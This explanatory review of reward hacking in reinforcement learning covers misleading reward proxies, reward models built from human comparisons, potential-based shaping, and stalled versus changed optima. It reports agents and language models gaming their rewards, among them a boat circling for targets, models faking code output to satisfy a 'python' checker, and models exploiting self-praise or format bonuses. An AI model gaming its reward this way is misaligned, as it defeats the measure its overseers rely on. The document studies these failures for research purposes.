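# Whether Reinforcement Learning Agents Are Drawn to Easy, Misleading Signals in Rewards Learned from Human Feedback

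## Reward proxies, reward models and what it means for a signal to mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it did. Training then adjusts the agent so that its later behaviour receives more reward. Researchers have used the method to build game players and robot controllers, and companies use it to shape how chatbots answer. In chess, the rules of the game determine the reward. But nobody has a rule that captures exactly what people want from a faithful summary or a tidy kitchen, so for these tasks developers train on a substitute.

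The *ground-truth reward* is the score that expresses what the designer or user wants. A *reward proxy* is any score that developers use in its place during training. It may be a *hand-written reward*, a rule or formula that a person writes, or a *reward model*, a neural network that developers train on human judgements and use to score behaviour.

Hand-written proxies have a poor record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions agents that collect intermediate rewards and never reach the goal. The best-known cases are a boat in a racing game that circled for bonus targets and a simulated bicycle that rode around its starting point. In both cases, the agent pursued a small or easily earned reward for the wrong thing. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) credit learned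 rewards with reducing such failures relative to hand-specified proxies, but they also list the exploitation of imperfect reward models among the problems that no version of the method can fully solve. The question is whether agents are still drawn to easy rewards when those rewards are learned rather than written by hand.

### How a policy learns from a reward

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. The simplest example in Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is a thermostat that observes the room temperature and switches a heater on or off, at first at random. Over many attempts, it learns that heating a cold room leads to more reward, and it may end with a policy such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". The *return* is the sum of rewards over one attempt, or episode, with later rewards usually counting somewhat less than early ones.

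For a language model, the policy is the model itself, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Lambert points out that this is far from the textbook setting. One prompt and one answer make up an episode, a single score covers the entire answer, and nothing is discounted, so reward and return are the same number. The policy also starts as a capable pretrained model, whereas a game agent typically starts from random behaviour.

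The usual training methods are *policy gradient* methods. They sample behaviour from the policy, score it, and change the probability of each sample in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. If a model's answers earn 0.2 on average, an answer that earns 1 has an advantage of 0.8 and one that earns nothing has an advantage of −0.2, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. In practice, behaviour that the policy never samples contributes nothing to the update. Once everything the policy does earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and learning stops, even if the behaviour is bad.

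The experiments repeatedly use two policy gradient algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy can move in one update, which *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) describes as a guard against large, destabilising changes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58.

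Developers of language models usually add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the trained policy away from its starting model. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising an answer from a probability of 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 costs $\beta \ln 50$ each time the answer appears, or about 0.39 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Raising an answer from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 costs only about 0.07. The penalty therefore favours whatever the model was already inclined to write.

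### How human choices become a reward

Casper and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a process with three steps. People evaluate samples of the model's behaviour, developers fit a reward model to those evaluations, and training then optimises the policy against the reward model. The evaluation is usually a choice between two answers, because people find it easier to pick the better one than to give either a numerical score.

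To turn choices into scores, developers assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states it for RLHF, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time. If they chose it in 90 out of 100 comparisons, the prediction is too low, and fitting increases the difference towards 2.2, where the formula gives 90%. Fitting uses a large set of comparisons and adjusts the network to assign as much probability as possible to the choices people made.

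Only differences in score matter, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction. The data also contain only the choices. If people picked the first answer both because it was correct and because it was longer, the data don't record those reasons for the network to learn from.

### Changed optimum and stalled training

A *misleading signal* is a part of the proxy that rewards behaviour the ground-truth reward does not favour. It can cause harm in two ways, which call for different remedies.

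One is the *changed optimum*, in which the misleading signal makes the wrong behaviour the best one under the proxy. For example, a reward model might score an accurate, short summary at 2.0 and the same summary padded with empty sentences at 2.3. A perfect optimiser would choose the padded summary, and more computing power or better exploration would only help it find that summary sooner.

The other is *stalled training*, in which the right behaviour still scores best but training settles on an easier, lower-scoring one. Suppose a proxy for mathematics problems gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution, 0.8 for a neatly laid out wrong one and 0 for anything else. The starting model writes neat wrong solutions 30% of the time and correct ones once in a thousand attempts. The average reward is about 0.24, so both kinds of solution have a positive advantage, and the correct one has the larger.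 But in a thousand samples, about 300 push the policy towards neat wrong solutions and only one pushes it towards correct ones. Soon nearly every answer is neat and wrong, and the average reward is almost 0.8. The policy then has little left to learn from except correct solutions, which it almost never produces. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of harm in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* and prove that, for a simplified class of policies, stalled training can last arbitrarily long.

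An experimenter who knows the right behaviour can tell the cases apart by comparing its proxy score with that of the trained behaviour. If the trained behaviour scores higher, the proxy has changed the optimum. If it scores lower, training stalled, and using a different starting model or removing the 0.8 might fix the problem.

The KL penalty blurs this a little. Casper and colleagues cite work that treats penalised training as a kind of Bayesian inference with the starting model as the prior. In this view, the ideal policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, scaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a correct answer has a starting probability of 1% and a reward of 1, while a wrong answer has a starting probability of 25% and a reward of 0.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy still writes the wrong answer more than three times as often as the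 correct one. Longer training would not help, even though the proxy ranks the two answers correctly.

### Three senses of "easy"

People who write about easy rewards mean at least three things by the word.

A signal can be easy because the starting policy already earns it often, as with the neat layout above. Shang and colleagues tested this with instructions that carried two constraints, such as a rule about how the response must begin, each worth half a point. When the starting model met one constraint far more often than the other, it could finish training having learned only that one. They caution that starting probability doesn't fully determine how easy a constraint is to learn, because in other lopsided pairs the model learned both quickly.

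A signal can also be easy because the agent can collect it repeatedly. If a delivery robot gets 10 points for reaching the door, which ends the episode, and 1 point for each pass over a marker on the floor, eleven passes earn more than the delivery. This meaning of "easy" applies mostly to games and robotics. A chatbot that receives one score per answer cannot be rewarded twice for the same answer, although it can use the same trick on every prompt.

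The last sense is that a cue is simple to detect. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, measured this by minimum description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels "cue present" and "cue absent" together with a classifier that predicts them from the model's inputs. A cue that a classifier learns quickly has a short description. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone when the prompt contained a target cue and in a negative tone when it didn't. A second, irrelevant cue accompanied the target during training. On test prompts where the two cues no longer occurred together, the easier the target was to detect relative to the irrelevant cue, the more the policies relied on it. Adding training prompts that contained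 only the irrelevant cue helped, but targets that were harder to detect needed more of these counterexamples. With a rating above 6 out of 10 as the target and the word "review" as the irrelevant cue, 5% of training prompts had to be counterexamples before the policy handled such prompts well. In a task built on counting whitespace, 50% had to be.

A signal can easily qualify as easy in one of these senses but not in another. A polite opening phrase is likely to occur and simple to detect, but it earns reward only once per answer. The floor marker gives reward without limit, but a robot that cannot walk may take a long time to reach it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran an arithmetic task with a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English. Whether a text is in English is a very simple cue, but at the start hardly any output qualified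 for reward. One of the models, Qwen, nevertheless learned to answer in Chinese. Anyone who claims that agents prefer easy signals therefore has to specify which sense of "easy" they mean.

### Random noise and goal misgeneralisation

Only some errors in a reward are misleading signals that a policy can follow. Egashira and colleagues define *random noise* as error that does not depend on the question or the answer once we know whether the answer is right, such as occasional random reversals of the verdict. A *systematic* error depends on some property of the question and the output, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to produce the keyword, but it cannot learn to control the random reversals.

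A checker that makes random errors can still reward good answers more than bad ones on average. If it wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, a good answer earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still rose from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But a model from another family collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were reversed, and under a fixed training budget with a KL penalty, noise can lower the final result as well as delay it.

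A *false positive reward*, a reward for behaviour that did not accomplish the task, can depend on the presence of a word. Egashira and colleagues changed a correct arithmetic checker so that it also accepted any answer containing "python". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. The model began writing code-like text and inventing the output, rather than just adding the word to its usual working.

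*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, because the reward itself is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the right-hand end. It had learned to move right, which had earned the full reward in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

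A misleading signal causes harm during training, when the proxy score rises but the ground-truth reward does not. In goal misgeneralisation, both are high until the environment changes. The experiment by Cruz and colleagues belongs with goal misgeneralisation, because the policy received the right reward for each prompt and the bias was in which cue it used. The experiment is relevant to misleading signals only by analogy.

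The analogy still has some basis. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often. A reward model is also a trained network, and Casper and colleagues note that it can generalise wrongly even from correctly labelled comparisons. If it has learned to reward length when people cared about thoroughness, that error becomes a misleading signal for the policy trained on it.

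### The argument and the evidence it needs

The case for expecting the old failure under learned rewards rests on three premises:

1. Under hand-written rewards, small or easily earned payments for the wrong thing capture agents.
2. Rewards learned from human judgements contain payments of that kind.
3. Policy training favours the easy ones over other errors in the reward.

The last premise is the easiest to take for granted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, comes close to asserting it, arguing that the optimiser shifts probability towards traits such as verbosity and deferential formatting because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. But a chatbot that becomes wordy under a reward model that favours length is weak evidence for the premise. Strong optimisation of any wrong reward tends to produce wrong behaviour, and wordiness might win because the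 reward model heavily over-rewards it, regardless of how easy it is. The distinction affects what developers should fix first. If the size of the error matters, they should find and shrink the largest errors, whereas if ease matters, a small error in rewarding a common habit may deserve attention before a large error in rewarding something the model never does.

To separate the effect of an error's size from the effect of how easy it is to exploit, an experimenter has to hold the size fixed and vary the ease. This requires several training runs in which the proxy over-rewards different traits by the same amount. The experimenter also has to know the ground-truth reward throughout and include a run without the error for comparison, because some traits become more common in training even when they aren't over-rewarded.

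Egashira and colleagues used a similar design. They gave full reward to any answer containing a chosen three-word or three-token sequence and repeated the run with many sequences. For each sequence, they recorded how often it appeared at the start of the run and its *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage, under the ground-truth reward, of the answers that contained it. Common sequences associated with wrong answers led to collapse. Common sequences associated with right answers led to a plateau, because nearly every answer eventually earned full reward and the advantages vanished. Rare sequences usually had less influence, and those associated with wrong answers disappeared before the policy could exploit them. The reward for including the sequence was the same in every run, so its size cannot explain the different outcomes.

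Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a setting closer to RLHF. One language model graded open-ended answers against written criteria, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it found a particular trait. They tested four traits (certain words, a blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) on an instruction-following dataset, VerInstruct, and a medical one, HealthBench. The policy never exploited the bonus in two of the eight combinations, and in the other six it began to do so between steps 68 and 478.

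| Dataset | Trait that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the trait was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the trait was more common among unsuccessful answers. In the three runs with the lowest ratios, 0.86 and under, exploitation began at step 301 or later. In the other three it began by step 116, though not in order of their ratios. The fixed format also spread more slowly than the other traits once the policy had begun to exploit it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained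 model to produce each trait, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. How soon a policy finds a bonus is evidently separate from how fast it can then use it.

Both experiments support the premise that training favours some errors over others of equal size. But in both, whether training favoured a trait depended partly on whether the trait tended to appear in good answers, which is not ease in any of the three senses. A harmless habit can grow because it accompanies real improvement. Wang and colleagues had six positive runs of one small model, and their suggestion that the two unexploited traits were too rare to find is a guess.

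Matching how often two errors occur at the start of training is also not enough to make them "equal size". Egashira and colleagues tested one checker that accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the correct answer and another that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker rewarded fewer wrong answers but did more harm.

The experimenters also chose the errors in all these runs. When a reward model is fitted to human comparisons, the data determine the sizes of its errors, so researchers have to measure how much it over-rewards each trait before comparing easy traits with hard ones.

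## Hand-written bonuses that change which behaviour is best

When a reward is hand-written, researchers can read its formula instead of estimating the size of its errors from data. In a simple enough environment, they can also calculate which behaviour earns the most reward. Hand-written rewards are therefore useful for testing the premise that agents are drawn to easy rewards for the wrong behaviour.

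Many of the known cases involve a *shaping reward*, an extra hand-written reward for intermediate steps that designers add to speed up learning. Without it, a reward that arrives only at the goal gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, because an agent that moves at random may never reach the goal, and then every advantage is zero. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, note that a reward this sparse can make learning prohibitively difficult.

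### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat race

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, quotes their account of what went wrong. At first, the agent earned a reward whenever it rode towards the goal and paid no penalty when it rode the other way. The agent rode in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. (Later papers often place the circles around the goal, which is not what Randløv and Alstrøm wrote.)

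Suppose the bonus is one point per metre of approach, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 points, but only once. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres takes the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away, so each lap earns 60 points. Seventeen laps earn 1,020 points, and the agent can keep circling to earn more.

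Forbes and colleagues, citing a 1999 paper, describe a soccer robot that received a reward for touching the ball. It learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. The designers presumably thought of touches as a step towards playing well, but a robot can touch a ball many times a second without playing soccer.

Clark and Amodei's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game whose own score was the misleading signal. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored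 on average 20% more than human players.

According to OpenAI, the agent also earned more by staying in the lagoon than it could have by completing the course normally. The reward had therefore changed which behaviour was best, and a better learning algorithm would not have made the boat finish the course. The same was true of the bicycle if its episodes ran long enough. In each case the signal was easy in the sense that the agent could collect it repeatedly, though hitting one target or riding one metre towards the goal was worth little.

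Famous failures don't show how often this happens. Experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who wrote flawed proxies by hand for several environments, give a better indication. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the nine settings. Pan and colleagues chose those proxies to study the problem, so five in nine is not the rate for ordinary engineering, but the result does show that a flawed proxy doesn't always do harm.

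### Bonuses that cancel along the way

Part of the answer is in Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. They asked which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their construction gives every state $s$, meaning a full description of the agent's situation, a number $\Phi(s)$ called its *potential*. Designers usually choose a potential that rises as the agent gets closer to the goal. When the agent goes from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

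$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. It is 1 when later rewards count in full and slightly less than 1 otherwise.

Now add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second step comes one step later, so its bonus counts $\gamma$ times as much and contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. Each later step cancels part of the one before it, until only the two ends are left:

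$$F(s_0,s_1) + \gamma F(s_1,s_2) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}F(s_{T-1},s_T) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

When designers set the potential of every final state to zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence where it starts, so the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the condition on final states. Without that condition, an agent could gain by choosing where the episode ends.

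An agent cannot increase its total discounted bonus by going around a loop under such a scheme. A loop of $L$ steps that returns to $s_0$ gives a total bonus of $(\gamma^L - 1)\Phi(s_0)$, which is exactly zero without discounting. With discounting and a negative potential, this total is slightly more than zero, but the loop also delays all later bonuses, which reduces their discounted value by exactly the same amount.

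Klassen illustrates the difference with a bicycle on a short road, where each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal and nothing for moves away from it. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the pair gains 1 point instead of losing 2. Without discounting, 300 moves back and forth earn 150 points, while riding straight to the goal earns only a little over 100. In the potential-based version, the potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, so a move back loses an extra 3 points. The pair of moves again loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

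Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a bonus without this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some of these bonuses are harmless, but their formula alone can't guarantee that they are safe in every environment.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) repeated the mistake from the bicycle example with a modern algorithm, PPO. Their agents had to reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid by passing through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. One version of the bonus rewarded every move towards the goal and did not penalize moves away from it. None of the 20 agents trained with this version learned the task. They calculate that shuttling between two neighbouring cells yields about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. Because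 the two values are so close, the failed runs may reflect a change in which behaviour is best, stalled training or both.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about which policy is best. It doesn't guarantee anything about how quickly an agent finds that policy or what the agent does in the meantime.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms, a potential-based bonus has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows each action in each state. An agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A badly chosen potential can therefore make training take much longer, as bad initial estimates can.

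Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest route around the obstacles. On the lava task, agents with the shortest-route potential learned faster than agents with no bonus. Agents with the straight-line potential did no better than agents with no bonus, and early in training they died in the lava more than twice as often.

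The deaths happen because the theorem requires both potentials to be zero in final states, which include death in the lava, while the potentials are negative everywhere else. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore raises the straight-line potential from about −0.5 to 0 and earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Every episode that ends in a final state collects the same total in bonuses, and dying forfeits the reward for reaching the goal, so lava is never the best choice. But PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of the episode, so an agent early in training, still moving almost at random, gets an immediate reward for dying.

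Other runs failed for reasons that remain unclear. On the wall task, some agents with a narrow field of view and the shortest-route potential got stuck in loops and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus that the discount factor creates for standing still. They shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but some runs still got stuck.

The benefits of shaping also vary. Ng, Harada and Russell reported substantial reductions in learning time in their experiments, which included grid worlds. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed over ordinary shaping, but the potential-based bonuses were much less sensitive to changes of scale and so needed less tuning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the theory and finds only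 partial accounts of when shaping helps. One, from Laud and DeJong, considers the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. When a bonus keeps that number small, the agent can learn by exploring a small critical region instead of the entire environment.

### A small bonus in the wrong place

A bonus that lacks the potential-based form may or may not change the best policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example that shows exactly when such a bonus changes the best policy.

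The agent starts in a *common* state, where the ground-truth reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays. Success takes it to a *middle* state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the *goal*, which has a large reward $M$. The next step always returns it from the goal to the common state. The agent runs forever, and its score is the average reward per step.

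With $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the middle state and one at the goal. Each round averages 102 steps and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best policy. The worst policy is to reach the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 in the middle state to encourage progress, so that its proxy reward is 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, moving on earns 21 points per round, or about 0.21 per step. Staying in the middle state earns 1 per step, almost five times as much. An agent that optimises the proxy perfectly will therefore stay one step short of the goal, which is the worst thing it can do by the ground-truth reward.

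The same bonus doesn't change which policy is best if the agent can leave the common state faster. With $\varepsilon = 1/15$, a round takes 17 steps on average, and moving on earns $21/17$, or about 1.24, per step under the proxy. Staying put earns 1 per step, so moving on is the best policy under the proxy too.

| Average reward per step | $\varepsilon = 1/100$ | $\varepsilon = 1/15$ |
|---|---|---|
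| Moving on, proxy | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Staying in the middle, proxy | 1 | 1 |
| Moving on, ground truth | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Staying in the middle, ground truth | −1 | −1 |

In general, staying is better when the proxy reward of the middle state exceeds $\varepsilon M/(1+\varepsilon)$. For $M = 20$, this threshold is about 0.198 when $\varepsilon$ is 1/100 and 1.25 when it is 1/15. The error is the same size in both columns of the table, but the columns differ in how long the agent has to wait before it can earn the real reward again.

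A potential-based bonus would have avoided the problem. Without discounting, it adds reward when the agent enters the middle state and subtracts the same amount over the rest of the round, so the agent gets no extra reward for staying there.

### Confusing reward with value

The bonus in the example is a natural mistake. The middle state leads to something good, and a designer who scores it generously is giving it credit for what comes next. The state has a low reward but a high *value*, which in this setting means the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent following the best policy can expect from that state onwards.

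Marklund and colleagues define a proxy $\hat r$ as *conflating* the reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ if, after rescaling and adding a constant, it is a mixture of the two:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad c > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. For the proxy with the bonus of 2 and $\varepsilon = 1/100$, it is about 0.1.

Their Theorem 1 concerns this three-state environment. Suppose the proxy always conflates reward and value to at least some degree $\beta$ above zero. However small $\beta$ is, if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal under the proxy has a ground-truth average of −1, the lowest possible. The proof works with $\varepsilon$ below $\beta/3$ and $M$ above $9/\beta^2$, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 means an $\varepsilon$ under 1/30 and an $M$ over 900. These bounds are conservative, since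 the worked example goes wrong with an $M$ of only 20.

The phrase "however small" needs qualification. The value of the middle state grows with $M$, so a degree of 0.1 adds roughly a tenth of the goal's reward to that state. This error is small compared with $M$ but can be large compared with the agent's average reward per step, which is the relevant comparison.

Marklund and colleagues name two properties of an environment that make training this sensitive. First, some states have high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their actual reward is well below average. They leave a general theorem for environments with these properties to future work.

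The boat race resembles this pattern because a boat finishes only once, while the targets in the lagoon reappear. Nobody has shown that the race meets the formal definition, though. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in an agent that stayed at the top of a ladder in the game Montezuma's Revenge under a learned reward, and they prove that fitting a reward to human choices can itself produce conflation.

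### How rare a completely safe proxy is

Skalse and colleagues proved that, under broad conditions, any interesting proxy that is simpler than the ground-truth reward will sometimes conflict with it. They call two such reward functions *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the ground-truth score.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic above the other two rooms combined, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone, with nothing in between. In that case, no set of rooms scores higher than another under the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

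The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can choose actions at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It earns 1.5 points under the true reward and 0.5 under the proxy. Another policy cleans only the attic and earns 1 point under both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that combination, with later visits discounted. If designers allow small random changes to a policy in every direction, the visit counts can also shift slightly in every direction. For two different weighted sums, some of those shifts will raise one and lower the other. Two reward functions can therefore avoid all conflict only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same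 score. Potential-based shaping avoids conflict because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current step, and a set of policies with room for those small random changes. Limiting the set to policies that already score well under the proxy doesn't help, because there is still room for small changes among them. It does help to limit the set to a finite list. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies on the list don't all behave alike, there is always a nontrivial proxy whose ranking of them is not identical to the ground truth's but never conflicts with it.

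They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", but they also call their definition arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable if it and the ground truth rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny or training would never visit either policy. In the three-state example with $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the proxy is hackable because it ranks staying in the middle state above staying in the common state, while the ground truth ranks them the other way round. The best policy under that proxy is still exactly the one the designer wanted.

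Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of hackability closer to what people worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the ground-truth reward on the behaviour of some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less ground-truth reward than the reference policy. Under this definition, the three-state proxy is no longer hackable with $\varepsilon = 1/15$, but it is with $\varepsilon = 1/100$ if the reference policy always moves on. On that policy's behaviour, the correlation between the proxy and the ground truth is about 0.995. A designer who checked the bonus against a well-behaved agent would see no problem, because such an agent spends less than 1% of its time in the state where the two rewards differ.

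### Why designers still use shaping

Designers accept these risks because training on the sparse reward alone often fails. Forbes and colleagues point to Dota 2, a complex team game where agents trained with shaping achieved the best results of their time. Sparse rewards were still a problem in 2026, and researchers were looking for ways to produce bonuses automatically. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the potential from a model that processes images and text. Even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, the optimal policy stays the same.

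To get the guarantee, the designer must express every piece of advice as a difference in potential. Some useful bonuses, such as a reward for seeing something new, don't start out in that form. Forbes and colleagues recall an agent with a bonus for surprise that became fixated on a screen of flashing random images. They developed a way to convert such bonuses into potential-based form. In two small test environments, the conversion kept agents from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases it also sped up training.

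Other papers use the idea without the guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping as a model for rewarding each step of a proof, but makes no formal claim, because the true value of a half-finished proof is unknown. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote the bonuses and was not required to make them potential-based. The paper treats bonuses given at every step as more dangerous than those given once for reaching a milestone, because they can reward the agent for delaying the end of the task. A one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers, but the agent cannot collect it repeatedly.

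## Training that settles on an easy reward when a better one exists

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but training can still stall before reaching it because the policy gradient update multiplies how good a behaviour is by how often the policy already produces it. A common behaviour with a decent reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare one with a better reward.

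### Probability times advantage

Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that picks one answer from a fixed list. Each answer $y$ has a *logit* $z(y)$, a number that training can adjust, and the *softmax* formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{z(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z(y')}}.$$

Adding 1 to an answer's logit makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to each of the other answers. Suppose that training takes very small steps and can change each logit without disturbing the rest. (In the paper, each answer has a vector of features, and the condition holds when these vectors are *orthonormal*, meaning that they have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another.) Policy gradient then changes each logit at the rate

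$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $A(y)$ is the answer's advantage. The factor $\pi(y)$ doesn't come from bad luck in sampling. It remains even when training averages over every possible answer instead of a sample.

A policy might give a mediocre answer a probability of 0.1 and the best answer a probability of 0.001. The rewards are 0.8 for the mediocre answer, 1 for the best, and −1 for everything else. The average reward is −0.818, so the best answer has the larger advantage, 1.818 against 1.618. But the policy samples the mediocre answer a hundred times as often, so that answer's logit grows about 89 times as fast.

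Suppose also that a great many answers share the remaining probability, so their logits hardly move. The table compares the start of training with when the mediocre answer reaches 99%.

| | Mediocre answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Advantage at the start | 1.618 | 1.818 |
| Logit growth at the start | 0.162 | 0.0018 |
| Probability later | 0.99 | 0.000011 |
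| Advantage later | 0.018 | 0.218 |
| Logit growth later | 0.018 | 0.0000025 |

The best answer's logit has risen the whole time, but its probability has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000 because the mediocre answer's logit has risen much more. The best answer's advantage is now twelve times the mediocre answer's, but its logit is growing over 7,000 times more slowly.

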